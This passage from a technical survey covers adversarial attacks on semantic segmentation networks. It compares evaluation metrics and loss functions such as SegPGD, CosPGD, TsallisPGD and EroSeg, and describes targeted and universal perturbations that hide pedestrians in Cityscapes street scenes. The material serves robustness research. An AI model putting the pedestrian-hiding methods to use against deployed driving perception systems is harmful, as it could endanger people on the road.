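$H$ is the share of the class that the attack has hidden, and $P$ is the share of the other pixels that it has preserved. Either is easy to maximise alone. Making the model label every pixel as road gives $H=1$, and leaving the image untouched gives $P=1$. Metzen and colleagues treat hiding the class as the attacker's primary aim and an inconspicuous output as the secondary one, and they balance the two with an adjustable weight.

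On Cityscapes images at half size, Fischer and colleagues hid more than 85% of the person pixels with a budget of about 10 levels and preserved more than 97% of the rest. Changing even 3% of the background can affect a larger area than the person being hidden. At that size, an image with a 5,000-pixel pedestrian has about 519,000 other pixels, and 3% of those is more than 15,000, three times the area of the pedestrian. Confining the perturbation to the person pixels left the background largely intact but hid fewer person pixels at small budgets.

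$H$ also counts any label other than $o$ as a success. An attacker who wants the pedestrian labeled as wall or pavement should use a stricter test that counts only the pixels whose predicted label matches the target map.

### Which pixels count

Evaluators exclude void pixels when scoring an attack, but they differ on whether to exclude the background too. Croce and colleagues object to the common practice of excluding it. They argue that an attacker has no reason to spare the background, so a robust model must withstand attacks on every pixel.

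Leaving background pixels out of the scoring changes the figures even without an attack. One ordinary ADE20K model that Croce and colleagues trained with an extra background class labelled 80.2% of pixels correctly with background excluded and 75.5% with it included. Under attack, excluding background can lower one score and raise another. In tests by Halmosi and colleagues, an adversarially trained Pascal VOC model kept 71.8% accuracy under attack with background included. Excluding background lowered its accuracy to 53.0% but raised its mIoU from 32.8% to 43.1%. The mIoU probably rose because object labels that the attack scatters over the background no longer count as false positives.

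### Averaging and object size

With more than one image, there are two ways to compute mIoU. The usual way adds up the pixel counts for each class over the whole dataset before dividing. The alternative computes an IoU for each class in each image and averages afterwards. For $M$ images, Halmosi and colleagues write these as

$$\text{CmIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{n} TP_{cn}}{\sum_{n}(TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn})}, \qquad \text{NmIoU} = \frac{1}{MK}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}.$$

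Suppose that, under attack, a model still segments a 9,000-pixel bird in one image perfectly but completely misses a 1,000-pixel bird in another. Adding up the pixels from both images before computing IoU gives the bird class 90%, while computing IoU for each image and then averaging gives 50%.

Rony and colleagues nevertheless call mIoU "biased towards small regions", which is true when comparing classes. mIoU weights every class equally, so a rare class that covers few pixels counts as much as road. Within a class, however, large objects count more than small ones because the pixels are added up before the score is computed.

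Halmosi and colleagues found this size bias in the robustness of real models. The table gives their results at 8/255 for two adversarially trained Pascal VOC models, using the most damaging of ten attacks for each image. Croce and colleagues trained the UPerNet, and Halmosi and colleagues trained the PSPNet.

| Model | Accuracy, clean → attacked | CmIoU, clean → attacked | NmIoU, clean → attacked |
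|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet | 92.8% → 71.8% | 72.1% → 32.8% | 74.1% → 13.2% |
| PSPNet | 79.1% → 46.2% | 23.3% → 5.9% | 36.1% → 13.3% |

Under attack, the UPerNet scores more than five times as high as the PSPNet on CmIoU, but the two are level on NmIoU. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the UPerNet has learned to preserve large objects at the expense of small ones. The label maps they print fit this explanation, since small birds disappear completely while much of a large bird survives.

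Averaging over images also has a weakness, because a class that is neither present in an image nor predicted there has an IoU of 0/0. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) similarly warns that zero denominators can make one of its fine-grained scores undefined. In the example with the cat and the sofa, 18 of the 21 Pascal VOC classes are absent. When the attack turns everything into background, skipping those classes gives an mIoU of 27%, while counting each as perfect gives 90%.

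Skipping them makes the score very sensitive to stray labels. If the model labels every pixel in that image correctly except for one background pixel, which it labels "boat", "boat" enters the average with an IoU of zero and the mIoU drops to 75%. Scattered false labels could therefore explain part of the low NmIoU in the table, alongside the loss of small objects.

*Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* recommends scoring individual images and objects alongside the usual mIoU, partly because this allows the worst cases to be reported. Cordts and colleagues had already proposed a score for Cityscapes that weights pixels by the size of the object they belong to. *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation* goes further and scores each object separately.

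An evaluator who uses several attacks can find the lowest accuracy by keeping the most damaging attack for each image. This does not work for CmIoU, because changing the attack on one image changes the totals for the whole dataset. Croce and colleagues start with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU, then go through the images in random order and switch attacks wherever that lowers the score further. They usually need only five to ten rounds before no switch helps, but another combination of the attacks might give a lower mIoU.

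## Losses that push pixels away from the true label

An untargeted attack needs a loss that rises as pixels move away from their true class. The number of misclassified pixels has no useful gradient, because it stays the same under a tiny change to the image and then jumps when a label flips. Cross-entropy on the true class rises smoothly, and early attacks used it unchanged from training. However, it is poorly suited to segmentation, and most new untargeted attacks since 2022 have tried to correct its shortcomings.

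### Where the cross-entropy gradient is largest

In the cross-entropy gradient, the true class's logit has the weight $p_y - 1$ and each other logit has the weight $p_k$. Together these weights form the gradient with respect to the logits,

$$\nabla_z \ell = p - e_y,$$

where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 at the true class and zeros elsewhere. Its squared length is

$$\|p - e_y\|_2^2 = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k^2.$$

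The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1-p_y$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal and largest when one class takes everything, so

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{K-1}}\,(1-p_y) \;\le\; \|p - e_y\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y).$$

Croce and colleagues prove the same lower bound and a slightly looser upper bound. Both bounds grow as $p_y$ falls, so the gradient is largest at pixels the model already misclassifies with full confidence and smallest at pixels it still classifies correctly with high confidence.

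With two classes, the gradient's length is exactly $\sqrt{2}(1-p_y)$. It is 0.14 at $p_y = 0.9$, 0.71 at the decision boundary ($p_y = 0.5$), and 1.40 at $p_y = 0.01$. A pixel at 0.01 is already misclassified, but it contributes about ten times as much as a pixel at 0.9, which the attack still has to flip. If 60% of an image's pixels are at 0.01 and the other 40% are at 0.9, the misclassified pixels supply 94% of the total gradient length.

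None of this would matter for a classifier with one label, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. In segmentation, where the sign comes after the sum over pixels, the longer gradients tend to win. (Length in the logits is only part of the story, since logits at different pixels also respond more or less strongly to the image.)

Cross-entropy also has no upper bound. Lowering a misclassified pixel's $p_y$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles its loss from 4.6 to 9.2 without changing its predicted label, so an attack can keep raising the average loss without raising its success rate.

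Most of the remedies amount to a weight $w_i$ on each pixel's cross-entropy gradient:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\nabla_x \ell_i(x^{(t)},y_i)\Big)\Big).$$

Only the ratios between the weights matter, because a common factor drops out with the sign.

### Splitting pixels into right and wrong

Gu, Zhao and colleagues introduced the first widely used weights in *SegPGD* (2022). At step $t$ of $T$ they are

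$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1-\lambda(t) & \text{if } \hat{y}_i = y_i, \\ \lambda(t) & \text{if } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i, \end{cases} \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}.$$

The attack starts with all its weight on correctly classified pixels and ends with nearly equal weights on correctly and incorrectly classified ones, so the loss is nearly plain cross-entropy again. If $\lambda$ stayed at zero, a pixel that had only just flipped could return to its true label while the attack worked on others.

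The schedule loses its advantage early. In the two-class example, the pixel at 0.01 contributes as much as the pixel at 0.9 once $\lambda$ reaches about 0.09, 18% of the way through the run. At the halfway point, the wrong pixel contributes more than three times as much as the correct one, even though its weight is 0.25 and the correct pixel's is 0.75.

Croce and colleagues went to the other extreme with masked cross-entropy, which sets $w_i = 1$ for correct pixels and $w_i = 0$ for wrong ones throughout. Their attack on mIoU, which favours rare classes, also divides the weight by the number of training pixels of the true class:

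$$w_i^{\text{masked}} = [\hat{y}_i = y_i], \qquad w_i^{\text{balanced}} = \frac{[\hat{y}_i = y_i]}{N_{y_i}}.$$

Here $N_{y_i}$ is that pixel count. If a class has a hundredth as many pixels as "road", each of its correctly classified pixels gets a hundred times the weight of a correctly classified road pixel.

The results of the unbalanced and balanced masks differ more at a budget of 12/255 than at 8/255. At 12/255, the unbalanced mask reduced the adversarially trained Pascal VOC model to 31.5% accuracy and 10.3% mIoU, while the balanced mask reduced it to 36.9% accuracy and 6.7% mIoU. Among five single attacks tested on 18 combinations of model and budget, the unbalanced mask gave the lowest accuracy in 11 combinations, and the balanced mask gave the lowest mIoU in 15.

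A mask makes the loss discontinuous. In the two-class case, a pixel's gradient has length 0.69 at $p_y = 0.51$ and zero at $p_y = 0.49$, so the loss does not keep the pixel misclassified once it crosses the boundary. Croce and colleagues warn that pixels may oscillate for this reason. The jumps in the loss also disrupt APGD, which uses the loss to choose its step size. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when computing the gradient, not in the loss that APGD monitors.

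### Weights that follow confidence

A smoother approach lets the weight fall gradually as a pixel becomes more wrong. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, use the cosine of the angle between the model's probability vector and $e_y$:

$$w_i = \cos(p_i, e_{y_i}) = \frac{p_{y_i,i}}{\|p_i\|_2}.$$

The weights in the two-class example are 0.99, 0.71 and 0.01. The pixel that is nearly certain to be wrong now counts a tenth as much as the one that is securely right.

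These figures treat the cosine as a fixed number at each step. Agnihotri and colleagues instead write the gradient of the whole product of cosine and loss, which they describe as fully differentiable. Taken literally, this would change the attack. With two classes, the product is largest when $p_y$ is about 0.42 and falls towards zero as $p_y$ does, so following its full gradient would keep pixels just past the decision boundary and pull more confidently misclassified pixels back towards it.

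The CosPGD paper criticizes SegPGD's split because it ignores how confident a prediction is and changes abruptly when a label flips. In the paper's measurements on DeepLabV3, another common segmentation network, the change in the gradient between steps grew during a SegPGD run and stayed level during a CosPGD run. After 100 steps on Pascal VOC with a perturbation limit of about 8/255, DeepLabV3's mIoU was 6.79% under plain PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost zero under CosPGD.

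The choice of loss can reverse a comparison between models when the attack is short. With three steps of SegPGD, PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3, but with five or more steps DeepLabV3 looked more robust. With CosPGD, DeepLabV3 looked more robust after only three steps. Agnihotri and colleagues also define a targeted version of CosPGD, which reverses the weighting so that pixels whose predictions are far from their target count most.

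The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Croce and colleagues use in a separate attack, needs no explicit weights. It measures how far two probability distributions lie from their average $m$:

$$\ell_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(e_y\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+e_y).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. Unlike cross-entropy, the loss has a ceiling, $\log 2$ or about 0.69. Differentiating it gives

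$$\nabla_z \ell_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac12\, p_y \log\!\Big(\frac{1+p_y}{p_y}\Big)\,(p - e_y),$$

which is the cross-entropy gradient with a weight that goes to zero as $p_y$ does. Croce and colleagues note that this would be a serious flaw in an attack on a classifier, where a confidently wrong label would yield no gradient at all. An attack on segmentation benefits, because it can leave such pixels alone. The weight falls slowly, though. In the two-class example the gradient lengths are 0.05, 0.19 and 0.03, so the pixel at 0.01 still contributes about two thirds as much as the pixel at 0.9.

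Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, reasoned that an attack with a small budget should concentrate on the pixels that are easiest to flip. They measure this by the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure, and set

$$w_i = e^{E_i}, \qquad E_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,i}\log p_{k,i}.$$

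They also tried the gap between the two most probable classes and two similar measures, with nearly identical results. Entropy doesn't depend on whether a pixel is classified correctly. A pixel at $p_y = 0.01$ has low entropy because the model gives nearly all the probability to one wrong class, but its weight can't fall below 1. The gradient lengths in the example become 0.20, 1.41 and 1.48, and the misclassified pixel still has the longest.

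Their other scheme drops a pixel from the loss only when the model gives it a wrong class with a probability of at least 75%, so pixels just over the boundary keep their full weight and are less likely to return to the true label. It did better than the entropy weights on every network they tested, and combining the two brought no further gain. Adding it to PGD raised the pixel success rate by up to 62.5 percentage points. The largest gains were on Cityscapes, where unweighted PGD often either gave the whole image one wrong class or changed only a few pixels. The scheme added little computation. On one Cityscapes network, attacking a single image took 61.7 seconds instead of 60.2.

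Maag and Fischer also compared the scheme with an attack that weights each pixel by its certified radius, the size of perturbation that provably cannot change its label. With a maximum-norm budget of 0.004, about one colour level, the certified-radius attack made the model mislabel 82.5% of Pascal VOC pixels. Replacing the radius weights with the mask, which takes less computation, raised this to 99.7%.

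### Margin losses

Cross-entropy's dependence on $1-p_y$ comes from the softmax, and an attack can avoid it by working with the logits directly. The simplest margin loss is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the true one:

$$\ell_{\text{margin}} = \max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y.$$

The margin loss subtracts the true class's logit from the largest wrong-class logit, so it is negative while a pixel is classified correctly and positive once the pixel is misclassified. Its gradient with respect to the logits is +1 for the wrong class with the largest logit, −1 for the true class and zero for the rest, so its length is $\sqrt{2}$ at every pixel. Misclassified pixels therefore no longer outweigh correct ones but count equally. Xie and colleagues' Dense Adversary Generation attack combined a mask with a margin against an assigned wrong class years before Croce and colleagues' masked cross-entropy.

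Croce and Hein added a refinement for classifiers, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. If $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits, it is

$$\ell_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

For a road pixel with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the DLR is −2/3. If a model's logits were ten times larger, at 40, 20 and 10, its predicted label and DLR would be the same, but the cross-entropy would drop from 0.17 to about two billionths and its gradient would fall almost to zero. Croce and Hein designed the DLR for such overconfident models.

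The DLR loss does not solve the problem of misclassified pixels. In a model with many classes, it keeps rising as the true class's score falls further below the highest score, so a segmentation attack would still need a mask or weights. The loss also requires at least three classes, so it cannot be used on a medical model that separates only polyp from background. Neither Croce and colleagues nor Matyasko and colleagues include it in their comparisons of segmentation attacks.

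### Tsallis cross-entropy

SegPGD, CosPGD and the Jensen–Shannon attack each fix how the weight depends on confidence. Matyasko and colleagues replaced them with a family of losses in which one parameter, $q$, controls that dependence:

$$\ell_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q} \qquad (q \neq 1).$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For any smaller $q$ it has a ceiling of $1/(1-q)$. Its derivative is

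$$\frac{d\ell_q}{dp_y} = -p_y^{-q} = p_y^{\,1-q}\cdot\Big(-\frac{1}{p_y}\Big),$$

and since $-1/p_y$ is the derivative of cross-entropy, the weight is

$$w_i = p_{y_i,i}^{\,1-q}.$$

For $q<1$ the weight rises with $p_y$, which favours correct pixels, while the factor $1-p_y$ in the gradient favours wrong ones. With two classes the length of the gradient is $\sqrt{2}\,p_y^{1-q}(1-p_y)$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

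$$\frac{1-q}{p_y} - \frac{1}{1-p_y} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_y^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

Pixels at this probability contribute most. With more than two classes, the formula gives the probability at which the lower bound on the length peaks, which is usually close enough to guide the choice of $q$.

At $q=0$ the loss is $1-p_y$. Its average over an image is the mean probability the model gives to wrong classes, which is a smooth approximation of the error rate. The weight is $p_y$ and the peak is at 0.5. In the two-class example, the gradient lengths are 0.13, 0.35 and 0.01, compared with 0.14, 0.71 and 1.40 for cross-entropy. The table shows this example for all the losses except the DLR, which needs a third class. In the table, the pixel at 0.5 counts as still correct, and only the ratios within a row affect the attack.

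| Loss | $p_y = 0.9$ | $p_y = 0.5$ | $p_y = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy ($q=1$) | 0.14 | 0.71 | 1.40 |
| SegPGD, halfway through the run | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0 |
| CosPGD, cosine held fixed | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Entropy weights | 0.20 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Margin | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Tsallis, $q=0$ | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
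| Tsallis, $q=-2$ | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The rows for CosPGD and Tsallis at $q=0$ are similar, and so are their results. On the adversarially trained Pascal VOC model that Matyasko and colleagues tested, accuracy was 88.8% under CosPGD and 88.9% under Tsallis at 4/255, 73.1% under both at 8/255, and 34.6% and 34.2%, respectively, at 12/255.

No fixed $q$ was best in every setting. On that model, the lowest accuracy came from $q=0.5$ at 4/255, $q=0$ at 8/255 and $q=-1$ at 12/255, and an ADE20K model showed the same pattern. The best $q$ therefore fell as the budget grew, which put more emphasis on confident pixels. Croce and colleagues had conjectured something similar to explain why their mask did best at large budgets and the Jensen–Shannon loss at small ones. Under a large budget, most wrong pixels lie far from the boundary and an attack can safely ignore them, whereas under a small one,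 many have barely crossed it and the attack still needs to work on them. The Cityscapes model didn't follow the pattern, with $q=-2$ best at 0.25/255 and $q=-1$ at 0.5/255 and 1/255.

The full attack, TsallisPGD, therefore varies $q$. Matyasko and colleagues tested six linear schedules on held-out images and chose the one from −2 to 1. The peak starts at $p_y = 0.75$, falls to 0.67 after a third of the run and 0.5 after two thirds, then drops to zero as the loss becomes cross-entropy. SegPGD also ends with cross-entropy, but it focuses on the pixels that are still correct for far less of its run.

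### The losses under one optimiser

A published attack combines a loss with a particular way of taking steps, so comparisons between these attacks are easy to distort. Croce and colleagues ran their own losses using APGD with a shrinking budget. The first 90 of 300 steps may use twice the actual budget, the next 90 may use one and a half times, and the last 120 are held to the actual budget. Each stage starts from the clipped result of the previous one. They added the shrinking budget because attacks sometimes got stuck. They ran SegPGD and CosPGD with ordinary PGD, which left their Pascal VOC model with accuracies of 45.3% and 56.6%, respectively, at a budget of 12/255.

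Matyasko and colleagues tested every loss with APGD, using 300 steps, one random start and the shrinking budget. On a Pascal VOC model of the same design and training, SegPGD now left 35.9% and CosPGD 34.6%, so much of their apparent weakness had probably come from the optimiser. Some of CosPGD's may also have come from the implementation. Croce and colleagues reimplemented the attack and describe its weights as using a sigmoid, which treats each logit separately, whereas Agnihotri and colleagues use softmax.

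The comparison covers seven models at three budgets each, which gives 21 settings. In each setting, the six attacks rank from 1 (strongest) to 6 (weakest).

| Attack | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU | Robust VOC model at 12/255: accuracy | Robust VOC model at 12/255: mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 53.1% | 23.2% |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 35.9% | 11.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 38.4% | 15.2% |
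| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 34.6% | 12.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 31.5% | 10.1% |
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 | 30.7% | 9.7% |

TsallisPGD had the best average rank on both scores. Counting ties, it gave the lowest accuracy in 16 settings and the lowest mIoU in 13. But the choice among the better losses matters much less than replacing plain cross-entropy. TsallisPGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points more than the best of the other losses, and by up to 22.4 points more than cross-entropy.

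Masked cross-entropy gave the lowest accuracy in the five settings where TsallisPGD did not. All five involve a PSPNet and a budget of at most 1/255. The gap was widest on a Cityscapes model at 1/255, where masked cross-entropy left 2.7% of pixels correct and TsallisPGD left 4.1%. CosPGD gave the lowest mIoU in four settings, including the same Cityscapes model at 1/255 and an ADE20K model at 8/255, where it led by 0.1 points. TsallisPGD had the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, at every budget on the three models that remain fairly accurate at 4/255.

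The choice of loss makes little difference when the perturbation budget is small relative to the model's robustness. At a budget of 4/255 on the robust Pascal VOC model, all six attacks left between 88.7% and 89.2% of pixels correct, and the attack using the mask was the weakest. Cross-entropy falls behind only when the attack can flip many pixels, because the flipped pixels then dominate its gradient.

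Changing the loss lowers accuracy more than scheduling $q$ does. In tests with fixed values at 12/255, accuracy was 52.4% with $q=1$ and 31.5% with $q=-1$. The schedule reduced it to 30.7%, less than one point below the result for $q=-1$. Keeping the best of several fixed values for each image reduced accuracy to 27.2%, but required running the attack several times.

### Using a pixel's history

Two other recent attacks, which Matyasko and colleagues did not test, choose pixels by different rules. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RP-PGD*, take into account how a pixel has behaved since the attack began. They sort pixels into three regions:

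- *True*: correct on the clean image and at every step so far.
- *Boundary*: correct on the clean image but wrong at some later step, even if the pixel has since gone back to its true label.
- *False*: wrong on the clean image already.

At step $i$ of $N$, the weights for the three regions are

$$\lambda_{\text{true}} = \frac{2N-i}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{boundary}} = \frac{i-1}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{false}} = \frac{1}{2N}.$$

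In a run of 100 steps, the true region's weight falls from 0.995 to 0.5, the boundary region's rises from 0 to 0.495, and the false region's stays at 0.005. The false region gets so little weight because its pixels hardly ever return to their true label. Fewer than 1% did in a run of plain PGD against a PSPNet.

The attack also works on the network's internal features. For each class, it averages the feature vectors of the true region's pixels into a prototype $P_c$, and then raises the average cosine similarity between the prototypes of different classes. If the prototypes of "cat" and "sofa" become alike, the last layers of the network can no longer tell the two apart. With $L_R$ as the weighted cross-entropy over the regions and $L_P$ as the average similarity, the combined loss is

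$$L_{RP} = 0.75\,L_R + 0.25\,L_P.$$

Tests that removed parts of the attack show which parts make it effective. Each test ran for 100 steps with a budget of 0.03, or 7.65 on the 0–255 pixel scale, against a PSPNet with some adversarial training.

| Parts of the loss in use | mIoU left on Pascal VOC |
|---|---|
| Prototypes only | 26.17% |
| True region only | 13.37% |
| True and boundary regions | 10.06% |
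| All three regions | 9.83% |
| All three regions and prototypes | 7.69% |

Adding the boundary region to the true region lowered mIoU by 3.3 points. This supports the concern about masks, because an attack on the true region alone permanently ignores each pixel once it has flipped. Prototypes have little effect on their own but lower mIoU by another 2.1 points when added last. The changing weights also helped. On an ordinarily trained PSPNet, without prototypes, they lowered mIoU to 0.61%, compared with 1.17% for the best fixed weights tried.

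A pixel that returns to its true label stays in the boundary region, whose weight is close to zero early in the run. This seems at odds with the design's purpose. SegPGD or a mask would immediately give that pixel the full weight of a correctly classified pixel.

### Spreading from the least confident pixels

EroSeg, the attack of Song and colleagues, at first includes only correct pixels whose highest class probability is below 0.8. The threshold then rises with each step $t$:

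$$\tau_t = 1-(1-0.8)\,e^{-0.8t}.$$

It reaches 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.996 after five, so the spread to confident pixels is almost complete within five steps. Object pixels have a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. This weighting also suits the mIoU on Pascal VOC, where 20 of the 21 classes are object classes.

Song and colleagues argue that a flipped pixel weakens its neighbours through the context they share. They also found that attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 has very little effect. The factor $1-p_y$ makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish at such pixels, which explains that result without reference to context. With a budget of 8/255, EroSeg reduced mIoU on Pascal VOC to below 5% after seven steps and below 3% after ten. It outperformed PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD at every run length from 3 to 50 steps.

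EroSeg and TsallisPGD first emphasize pixels of similar confidence, then move in opposite directions. At $q=-2$, the Tsallis gradient peaks at $p_y = 0.75$, just inside EroSeg's first threshold. EroSeg then adds increasingly confident pixels, while TsallisPGD shifts its emphasis to pixels that are close to flipping or already wrong. Each order may suit its purpose, since EroSeg is meant for the short attacks used in training and TsallisPGD for 300-step evaluations. Song and colleagues report only mIoU and did not test TsallisPGD, so their results don't show which order does more damage over a long run.

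## Losses that pull pixels toward a chosen class

A targeted attack can use the same cross-entropy as an untargeted one, but it replaces the true class $y_i$ with the target $t_i$ and lowers the loss instead of raising it. This removes the main weakness of untargeted cross-entropy, because pixels contribute less as they approach their target. The remaining difficulties come from pixels far from their target and pixels whose labels must stay the same.

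### The gradient fades at the target

At a single pixel with target class $t$, the loss is

$$\ell^{\text{tgt}} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the first term is −1 for the target's logit and zero for the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$. Together they give

$$\nabla_z \ell^{\text{tgt}} = p - e_t,$$

where $e_t$ has a 1 at the target class and zeros elsewhere. PGD now subtracts each step instead of adding it.

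For the road pixel with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for road, pavement and car, an attack with the target "car" pushes the car logit up with a weight of 0.96 and pushes road and pavement down with weights of 0.84 and 0.11. The untargeted attack would push road down with a weight of only 0.16 and would raise pavement more than car. At the start, the targeted loss therefore pushes on this pixel's logits about six times as hard as the untargeted loss, but it lowers the logit for pavement, the wrong class that would be easiest to reach.

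The length of the gradient has the same bounds as before, with the target's probability in place of the true class's, so it goes to zero as $p_t$ goes to 1. In a two-class model, a pixel that the attack has securely flipped might have $p_t = 0.99$ and $p_y = 0.01$. Its gradient has a length of 0.014 under the targeted loss and 1.40 under the untargeted loss, which is about 100 times as long. The targeted loss also cannot fall below zero, so the attack can gain almost nothing more from such a pixel.

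The gradient shrinks gradually as $p_t$ rises. A pixel takes its target label as soon as $p_t$ is the largest of the $K$ probabilities, and with 150 classes that can happen at $p_t = 0.3$. The gradient's length is then still at least 0.7, about half its maximum. This helps keep the new label in place, but it means that part of the attack is spent on pixels that already have their target label.

### Pixels out of reach and pixels in conflict

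The same formula gives the most influence to the pixels furthest from their target. With two classes, a pixel at $p_t = 0.01$ has a gradient of length 1.40 and a pixel at $p_t = 0.4$ has one of length 0.85, although the second is much closer to flipping. If the budget is too small to flip the first pixel, its gradient only interferes with flipping other pixels.

An attack can also steadily reduce its average loss without improving its success rate. Raising a pixel's $p_t$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers its loss by 4.6 but leaves its label unchanged, whereas raising $p_t$ from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the loss by only 0.4 but changes the label in a two-class model. Untargeted attacks have a similar problem, since they can improve their average loss by making already misclassified pixels more wrong.

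The other difficulty, as Metzen and colleagues point out, is that the gradients for different target pixels may point in opposite directions. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the model grows more confident at pixels that already have the target label, and increasing that confidence can counteract the changes needed at other pixels. This problem does not arise with an image classifier, which has only one output.

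The conflict is sharpest when an attack must hide a small object and preserve everything else. Suppose a half-size Cityscapes image contains a pedestrian of 5,000 pixels, each at $p_t = 0.01$, and about 519,000 other pixels, each at $p_t = 0.99$. The two-class formula gives gradients whose lengths sum to about 7,000 for the pedestrian pixels and about 7,300 for the others. The preserved pixels therefore contribute about as much in total as the pedestrian pixels, even though each one contributes almost nothing.

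### Weights for hidden and preserved pixels

Metzen and colleagues deal with the conflict in two ways. They first split the loss into a part for the pixels to hide, $C$, and a part for the remaining pixels, $B$, and put a weight $\omega$ between them:

$$L^{\omega} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\omega \sum_{i \in C} \ell_i^{\text{tgt}} + (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in B}\ell_i^{\text{tgt}}\Big).$$

At $\omega = 1$ the attack ignores the background, at $\omega = 0$ it only preserves the background, and at $\omega = 0.5$ the loss is half the ordinary one. The attack also sets a pixel's loss to zero once the model gives that pixel the target label with a probability above $\tau = 0.75$. In the pedestrian example, this removes all 519,000 background pixels from the first step. A background pixel comes back into the loss only when the attack lowers its target-label probability to 0.75 or less.

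An attack on a single image may need neither a weight nor a threshold. Fischer and colleagues hid most of the person pixels in single images using only plain cross-entropy to the target map. They attacked an FCN with an overlap score of 55.5% on clean images. Their attack changed each colour value by one level per step and took about 12 steps with a budget of 10 levels. When they restricted the finished perturbation to the person pixels, without recomputing it, most of those pixels stayed hidden. This suggests that the changes on the people themselves matter most.

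Metzen and colleagues attempted the much harder task of finding a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that hides the pedestrians in any street scene. To find it, they averaged the gradient over 1,700 Cityscapes training images with pedestrians and took 60 steps. They then added the pattern to validation images they had not used in the search. The model was again an FCN, which scored 64.8% on clean images, and the images were again half size.

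The weight now made a large difference. At a budget of 10 levels, the unweighted loss hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels while preserving 96% of the background. These figures were 70% and 94% with $\omega = 0.9$, 83% and 91% with $\omega = 0.99$, and 92% and 86% with $\omega = 0.9999$. For the 5,000-pixel pedestrian in the example, $\omega = 0.99$ would give the two parts of the loss about equal total weight. Metzen and colleagues settled on 0.9999, which counts one pedestrian pixel as much as 9,999 background pixels.

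Raising $\omega$ from 0.999 to 0.9999 hid another 4% of the pedestrian pixels but damaged another 3% of the background, which in the example means 200 more pixels hidden and over 15,000 more damaged. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on who might look at the output. Metzen and colleagues concede that a person inspecting the label maps closely would probably become suspicious, because the maps look patchy.

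They used the same method, without the weight, to make the model output one fixed street scene for every input, averaging over all 2,975 training images. The table gives both sets of results on the validation images. The success rate for the fixed scene is the share of all pixels whose label matches the target, so it includes pixels where the input scene already had that label.

| Budget (levels) | Fixed scene: pixels matching | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background preserved |
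|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

At 20 levels, the universal pattern for the fixed scene contains visible traces of that scene, such as horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. Given the pattern alone, the network predicted something close to the target. The pattern is in effect a faint picture of the scene that the network weights more heavily than the photograph. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits the network's ability to recognise things at low contrast, which is normally useful.

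The remaining errors in the pedestrian attack have two causes. With a budget of 10 levels, the perturbation hid practically all of the pedestrian pixels in the training images, so the 8% that stayed visible in the validation images are a failure to generalise. The search did not fully preserve the background even on the training images, where the preserved share (87%) was about the same as on the validation images (86%). Perturbations made for one image at a time achieved both aims almost perfectly at the same budget. Hiding pedestrians and preserving the background therefore conflict only mildly within one image, but severely when a single perturbation has to work on many.

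### Removing finished pixels altogether

Where Metzen and colleagues drop a pixel at 75% confidence, an attack can also drop it as soon as its label is right. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, proposed such an attack for medical images, the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack. It does not use cross-entropy. At each step $s$ it raises the model's score $g_{t_i,i}$ for the target class, but only at the pixels that do not have that label yet:

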